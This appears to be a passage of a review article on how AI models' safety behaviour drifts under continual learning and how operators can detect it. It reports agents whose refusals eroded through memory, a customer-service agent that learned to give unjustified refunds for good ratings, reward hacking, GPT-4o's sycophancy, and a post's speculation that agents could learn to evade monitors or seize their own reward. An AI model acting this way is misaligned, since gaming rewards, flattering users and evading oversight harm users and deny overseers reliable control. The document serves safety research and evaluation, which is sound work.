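Memory made agents much less safe without any change to their weights. A coding agent built on a Qwen3 model with 480 billion weights spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies. With these notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Instructing it to treat the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then gave an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to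 associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe behaviour rose abruptly.

The tool experiments are harder to interpret as drift because they had no earlier safety score for comparison. Agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of these cases were unsafe, but the agents may have been this unsafe from the start. The workflow experiment did include a before-and-after test. An automatic search for better coding performance produced a workflow that generated three answers and combined them. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured detailed answers, even when the detail was harmful.

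*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar problem in agents built on five different models. Reusable skills that helped with harmless tasks also made the agents more likely to take unsafe actions when a request was harmful. Checking each action before the agent carried it out reduced the unsafe actions and kept the benefits.

*Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, argues that routine customisation can make unsafe behaviour recoverable while usefulness stays flat or improves. Its abstract proposes testing safety and usefulness before and after each adaptation but reports no experimental results. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results are better evidence for the pattern, although their models answered single requests and did not act as coding agents.

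### Learning a general trait from a narrow fault

A model can also become less safe by learning something new. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

This differs from forgetting because the model generalises too broadly from the new training, as though it had learned a general trait that accounts for the insecure code. The two can occur together. A model that has lost its refusals may comply with harmful requests, while a misaligned one may give harmful advice in reply to an innocent question. Rehearsing refusals might therefore fix the first problem but not the second.

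The shared trait appears to correspond to particular directions in the network's activations. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) cites several studies that found the same directions behind harmful answers on different subjects, which is also why persona vectors can detect such shifts. The effect varies between questions, however, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model's activations on a question helped predict how badly the trained model would answer it.

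Gulati and Raval tested how much harmful training data it takes to make a model misaligned. They trained Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights that reads images and text, on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions about other pictures, and a judge model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. The original model scored 1.4. The score rose to 39.1 when 10% of the 1,500 training examples were harmful, and to 70.7 when all of them were. A company that trains on its users' conversations could plausibly let some harmful examples through, although 10% would be a lot.

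The exact figures warrant caution. The paper reports the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the 10% mixture and for a smaller adapter trained entirely on harmful data, so one may be a mistake. The main scores also count only the worst of three answers to each question, and the judge was instructed to choose the higher score when in doubt. Averaging the three answers lowered the top score from 70.7 to 55.2.

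The model scored only 41.2 on questions without pictures, so a text-only safety test would have understated the problem. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject reduced the main score from 70.7 to 40.8. Gulati and Raval studied one round of harmful training and did not test whether the damage grows over repeated updates.

In research at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat at their training tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. An agent that learns from rewards during deployment could find similar shortcuts without anyone giving it harmful examples.

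### Could an agent's goals change after release?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that continual learning could change what an agent is trying to achieve. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add others that reinforce good behaviour. After release, the agent learns from its job, which may reward the wrong things. The post compares this to people paid by the hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time.

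An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. For example, an agent that has learned to be helpful, harmless and honest might meet a case where these conflict and decide that one of them always comes first. A model that forgets each conversation would lose this conclusion, but a continual learner could store it and apply it everywhere. If many copies share a memory or weight updates, one copy's conclusion could spread to the rest.

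Continual learning would also remove what the post calls the last-mover advantage of safety work. Safety training and testing are currently the last steps before release, but an agent that keeps learning will change after them, so the test results can go out of date. Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data also protects less, because the agent may encounter that material later. Monitoring could become less effective too, since an agent that sees how a monitor scores its actions may learn to evade it.

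The post gives several reasons for doubt. Companies could limit how far an agent may drift from the version they tested, or store what it learns as readable text, and the post calls it somewhat unlikely that they will publicly release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates. They could also repeat the agent's character training every day, and continual learning would let them correct bad behaviour faster. Other researchers disagree that agents will question their main goals, since an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching. One commenter suggested that an agent and its overseer could improve together, but added that the post had missed the risk that the agent might seize control of its own reward.

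The claim that reflection will change an agent's goals rests on analogies with people, and the post includes no experiment showing this. The loss of the last-mover advantage is more certain, because it happens whenever training continues after the final safety test. Developers can respond by adding safety training to every update. The evidence on refusals is mixed so far. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, a short repair stage restored little. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, safety training during every update kept harmful compliance low through all three tasks but caused heavy over-refusal. Neither experiment tested whether a model's goals had changed.

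### Does safety fade faster than skill?

None of these studies fairly compares the loss of safety behaviours with the forgetting of earlier tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado come closest, because they measured both in the same runs. With no protection, Llama's harmful compliance rose by an average of 27.7 points, while scores on earlier tasks fell by no more than 2.3 points on average from their peaks. But the models' refusals came from their original training, whereas they had learned those tasks only one or two updates before, and the study did not test older skills.

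The scores also use different scales. The judge marked each reply as either harmful or safe, so a small change in a model's preferences could turn a refusal into compliance. The code and summary scores measured similarity to a reference answer, which can fall gradually.

*CapTrack* (2026) compared several kinds of ability in models trained further on legal or medical material. Robustness and default behaviours degraded more than knowledge did. This suggests that a model's tendencies may be more fragile than its knowledge, but default behaviours are not the same as refusals of harmful requests.

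A fair test would start with refusals and skills that the old checkpoint gets right equally often and that the new data don't exercise. Researchers would then give each request several times to the old and new checkpoints, and compare refusals with skills by the share of right answers that became wrong. They would also need to count harmless requests that the new checkpoint wrongly refuses, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise appear to have lost no safety.

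## What has been seen in systems in use, and how can an operator catch drift?

Evidence from products is harder to interpret than laboratory evidence because companies rarely publish exactly what they changed. Most of it also concerns models that engineers trained offline and then released. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable general models by January 2026. Some narrower products already retrain on user behavior, in one case every couple of hours.

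### Changes between releases

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried other numbers, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the number was prime. The June model had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the answer from running as written even if the code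 inside was correct. The study still showed that the policy had drifted, and customers whose software ran the answers directly would have had to fix it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did more harm. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had started flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes made together, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

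OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower and mostly harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company found the increase because a safety researcher had seen "goblin" a few times and asked colleagues to include the words in a check of the model's verbal habits. The increase did not look alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

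The goblin mentions were concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same problems and found that the reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

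The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without its instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI suggests that such a habit can grow stronger when engineers reuse a model's answers in later supervised training, and it found many creature words in the data for GPT-5.5. It retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid goblins.

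The goblin investigation gives better evidence of a cause than the other two cases, because OpenAI could look at the rewards and compare training with and without the instructions. Outsiders can't repeat that analysis. None of the three cases shows how often releases cause drift, since people investigate the changes they happen to notice.

### Systems that update often

The code editor Cursor uses a model called Tab to suggest a programmer's next edit, and trains it on whether users accept the suggestions. In the example the company gives in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and no suggestion earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

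0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making suggestions only when p is above 25%. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Those figures measure the behaviour that Cursor rewarded, not what the model may have lost.

*Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a smaller production system, LEAP, which predicts how fast a training job will run on different hardware. LEAP retrains its model every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, holding out the most recent day for testing. Each job it places becomes training data for the next night's model, so its choices affect what it learns, as they do for an RL agent. LEAP makes numerical predictions and has no general skills to preserve, so it is more useful as an example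 of managing frequent updates than as evidence about forgetting.

Language models that learn from live use are still mostly prototypes. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects an agent's conversations, trains a LoRA adapter on them in the background and loads the new adapter while the agent keeps running. They tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had to follow complex rules while another model tried to talk it out of following them. They gave it 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

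Before training, the model kept to the rules in 27.2% of cases. With self-distillation (SDPO), it reached 75.2%, and its success rate on earlier groups ended an average of 4.2 points below its best. Putting earlier examples in the context instead left it at 24.1%, with 8.9 points of forgetting. SDPO looks better here than in *Denser ≠ Better*, where the model lost much of its ability in maths and tool use, but the two experiments measured different things. All five groups in *CLaaS* came from the same category of task, and Fallah and colleagues did not report whether the model got worse at anything else. With one of the RL algorithms in *CLaaS*, keeping each conversation for up to 25 updates helped, but keeping it for 50 made performance collapse.

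Evidence over long periods is even scarcer. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studied models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights that learned every night from user feedback, and found forgetting when the lessons covered the models' skills unevenly. It notes that earlier tests of its underlying methods covered one round of improvement, not weeks of nightly updates, and that it had no long-term results for comparison.

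### Testing a single update

The company's engineers can't wait for that evidence to decide whether to release the next version of the assistant. They can start with a fixed set of prompts covering the behaviour they want to keep, such as tables, travel questions and refusals. They run these prompts on the old and new checkpoints with the same instructions and sampling settings, and score both sets of answers the same way. They should choose the largest drop they will accept before they see the results, or they will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

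Random variation limits how small a drop they can detect. Suppose the old checkpoint refuses a share p of harmful requests and the new one a share q. With separate prompts for each version, the number needed per version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the test flags one harmless update in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real drop of this size four times in five.

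| Refusals, old version (%) | Refusals, new version (%) | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90 | 430 |
| 95 | 93 | 2,200 |
| 95 | 94 | 8,200 |
| 99 | 98 | 2,300 |

Many safety tests are much smaller than this. A test with 100 prompts would miss a fall from 95% to 90% about three times in four.

The prompts also have to be independent. If the engineers write 220 harmful requests in ten wordings each, they have 2,200 prompts, but a model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the others. If the correlation between responses to different wordings of the same request is 0.5, the set gives only about as much information as 400 independent prompts.

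Giving both versions the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, because the engineers can then count individual answers that changed, including the negative flips described earlier. If 3% of prompts go from refusal to compliance and 1% go the other way, the net drop is the same two points, and about 780 prompts are enough for 80% power. On average, 23 answers would change for the worse and 8 for the better, an imbalance that would rarely happen by chance. The saving shrinks if the model's answers vary a lot from one run to the next, and disappears if the two versions' answers are unrelated.

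A test that finds no significant drop does not show that an update is safe, because a small enough test will rarely detect a drop. A better rule is to set the largest acceptable drop, say two points, and pass the update only if the measured drop plus the margin of error is below that limit. With 2,200 separate prompts per version and refusal rates near 95%, the margin is about 1.3 points, so the measured drop must be below 0.7 points.

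### A trial on few users, and a way back

An update that passes its tests can go to a small share of users first, which software engineers call a canary deployment. The engineers then see requests they did not think to put in their test set. But a small trial is poor at catching rare failures. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a trial of 10,000 requests will include only about ten harmful ones, far too few to tell a 95% refusal rate from a 93% one. The trial also has to measure more than whether users like the update, since OpenAI's trial users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o.

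When something goes wrong, operators often respond by retraining. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) argues that this can make matters worse, because if the apparent drift comes from corrupted data, retraining fits the model to the corruption. The paper proposes retraining only when the evidence passes three checks, alerting a person when there are signs of drift but the evidence fails the checks, and rolling back a retrained model that fails a two-stage canary trial.

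A score may also fall in production because users' requests have changed. *G-CAST* (2026), which studies a shopping agent in use, found that the estimated performance of an unchanged checkpoint fell as customers' demands expanded over four periods. Engineers can check for this by running the old checkpoint on the new requests. If it scores as low as the updated one, the update probably didn't cause the drop.

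Rollback is easy only if someone has prepared for it. LEAP saves each night's model as a separate, immutable version, and a pointer determines which version the system loads, so operators can switch models by changing the pointer, without any new code. LEAP keeps old versions only for a limited time. Engineers who want to measure slow drift need to exempt the original checkpoint from such a limit.

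Restoring the old weights doesn't remove everything the faulty version left behind. Its answers may already be in the stored training data, as the goblins were, and notes it wrote may still be in the agent's memory. Engineers should set aside the data produced since the update until they know what went wrong.

### Many tests, many errors

At a 5% false-alarm rate, twenty harmless updates produce one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is 64%. If the engineers test ten independent kinds of behaviour, only about 60% of harmless updates will pass all ten tests. People who see frequent false alarms tend to ignore them. One remedy is to repeat a failed test on fresh prompts and act only if it fails again. This cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, but also reduces the power from 80% to 64%.

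The rule that puts the burden of proof on the update has the opposite problem, because each test has some chance of letting a harmful version through. If that chance is up to 5% per test, the guaranteed limit on the total chance reaches 100% after 20 tests and is then useless. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) addresses this for policies that go on being trained and tested indefinitely. It fixes a total error budget, α, for the system's whole life and releases a shrinking part of it at each step. In the simplest version, counting from k = 0, test k gets

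α / ((k + 1)(k + 2)).

These fractions, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to 1, so the total chance of a wrong release never exceeds α. If α is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twentieth 0.012%. Later tests must be stricter, and the twentieth needs about 2.6 times as many prompts as the first to detect the same difference with the same power. The paper's own method, Dejavu, wastes less of the error allowance. It carries allowance forward to the next test when an update passes, and when one fails, it first tests the next candidate on the data it already has.

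The choice of what to test matters as much as the error rate. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) simulated AI systems that kept revising how they analyse data, with a 5% limit on their rate of wrong decisions. When updates were tested only for better performance, versions above the limit got through in every run. When every update also had to pass a check against the limit, no version above it got through in 20 runs, though with so few runs the true failure rate could be as high as 16%. The check added new test scenarios when an update introduced a new decision rule or started using a new feature of the data. With this check, the systems reached only 82% of the power that a perfect judge of updates would have allowed.

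A test set can also be built from past failures. *ESCROW* (2026) replayed four 15-day periods of feedback from a production system called FinDAS, each with 210 cases. The agent learns by revising a stored bank of material, without changing its weights. When it did not keep its solved cases for later rounds, its success on them fell from 0.857 to 0.7 by the fourth round. When it used those cases to guide and test its revisions, success stayed near 0.84, and it handled new cases about equally well.

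### Drift that passes every comparison

Suppose each weekly update lowers the assistant's refusal rate by 0.3 points, starting from 95%. With 2,200 prompts per version, comparing each week's model with the previous one will raise an alarm about 7% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had changed. After 20 updates, the refusal rate has fallen to 89%, but most of the weekly comparisons raised no alarm.

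Comparing every version with the original checkpoint would solve this problem. The gap reaches 2.1 points by the seventh update, and the same test detects a gap of that size about four times in five. After 20 updates, it would almost certainly detect the gap. Engineers still need the weekly comparison because it shows which update caused a sudden drop. They also have to update the answer key for intended changes, such as the new leave rule.

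Researchers in medical statistics call this gradual decline bio-creep. *BRIDGE* (2026) examined how it can start with updates that only seem to be improvements. Across five collections of models and data, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted by a simple rule based on validation scores were no better, or were worse, on new data. One cause is that engineers who try many versions and keep the highest scorer tend to pick one that was lucky on the test. Reusing the same test set to choose updates has this effect too, so engineers should set some prompts aside and use them rarely.

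*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating driving software, shows that measured forgetting depends heavily on the reference point. Its backward transfer metric compares a planner's later performance on a task with its performance just after learning that task. In simulated driving, this change was only −0.007, but the planners' driving scores had fallen by 0.135 from the original checkpoint. Nearly all of that drop happened while the planners were learning the new task, before the period that backward transfer covers. In the main experiment, each update also changed success to failure, or the reverse, in 26% to 29% of scenarios outside the group being learned, while the overall success rate outside that group fell by only 0.6 to 6 points.

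### Checking a model from outside

Customers, journalists and regulators often can't see a model's weights or probabilities, so they can only send prompts and read answers, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did. Fixed questions work well for checking a known skill, but an outsider may want to know whether anything about the model has changed.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin propose a test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both versions and measures the similarity of every pair. If the versions are the same, two answers from different versions should be as similar, on average, as two from the same version. The test uses the quantity

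gap = (similarity within old) + (similarity within new) − 2 · (similarity between old and new).

Suppose similarity is 1 when two answers have the same format and 0 otherwise, and the probability that the assistant uses a table has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. Two old answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.58. Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives a gap of 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. The gap would be zero if the assistant's use of tables had not changed. To check whether a measured gap could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap at least as large.

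Gao and colleagues compared the text itself instead of its format. Their test typically detected the alterations they tried 77% of the time, using about ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

That comparison was possible because anyone can download Llama. With a closed model, an outsider needs answers collected before the change, and can't collect more if the company has withdrawn the old version. The test also can't identify a cause, because changing the hidden instructions, compressing the weights to save money or sending some requests to a different model can all alter the answers without further training. Like KL divergence, the gap includes harmless changes of wording, so someone still has to read the answers.

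### Testing where a system is heading

All of these procedures depend on having one new version to test. If every user's copy of an assistant learned separately, a company with 10,000 users would have 10,000 constantly changing versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every step of such a system. They propose studying the paths its behaviour can take, both before and after release.

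Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system in a sandbox, a controlled environment where each copy learns over many sessions. Some copies would get inputs written by the evaluators, including attacks. Others would interact with simulated users who respond to their actions, or would choose their own next task. At intervals, the evaluators would turn learning off, test each copy's abilities and tendencies, and turn learning back on. They would turn it off because a system that learns from its tests could learn to pass them instead of becoming safer, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns.

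These runs would also provide data to train a monitor that forecasts drift. Each example would contain a copy's state, the experiences it was about to have and the behaviour that evaluators later measured. With enough examples, the monitor could predict, for instance, that an assistant whose users often argue with its refusals is likely to become too compliant within a month. The operator could pause learning or roll it back before that happened.

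Pacchiardi and colleagues concede two obstacles that may be fundamental. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails. Suppose two copies of an agent differ by 0.001 on some scale and each update increases the difference by 10%. After 73 updates, the difference exceeds 1. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 24 updates. If each update halved the difference, the copies would become more alike and easier to forecast.

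The second obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience. Every copy in the sandbox might settle into a safe pattern, while an unusual sequence of inputs after release could lead to a harmful one. In both cases, one bad run is enough to prove that the problem exists, but no number of good runs can rule it out. An attacker could also search for inputs that the sandbox missed.

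Nobody yet knows how serious these obstacles are for real systems. To find out, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start with today's assistants, which already adapt through context and memory. They also want developers to choose update rules that make small differences shrink, and to limit how much a system can learn before someone tests it again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly suggests that regulators could require a new evaluation whenever a model drifts a set distance from the tested version. It also suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusals after each update, but says suitable tools don't exist yet. Neither group's proposals have been tried on a general model that changes its weights in use.

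### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider must assess a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, before putting it on the market and again after a substantial modification. Changes through continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release and to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later learning. These duties do not apply yet, and the company's leave assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

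The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Under its December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission each time, but a change outside the plan may need one.

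Both systems work best when a developer can say in advance what an update will change. For example, a maker of software that reads scans can plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and set a minimum accuracy for release. Policy drift is harder to plan for because it consists mostly of unintended changes. A plan can still require tests for these changes and set limits on them, but only for behaviour that someone has thought to measure.
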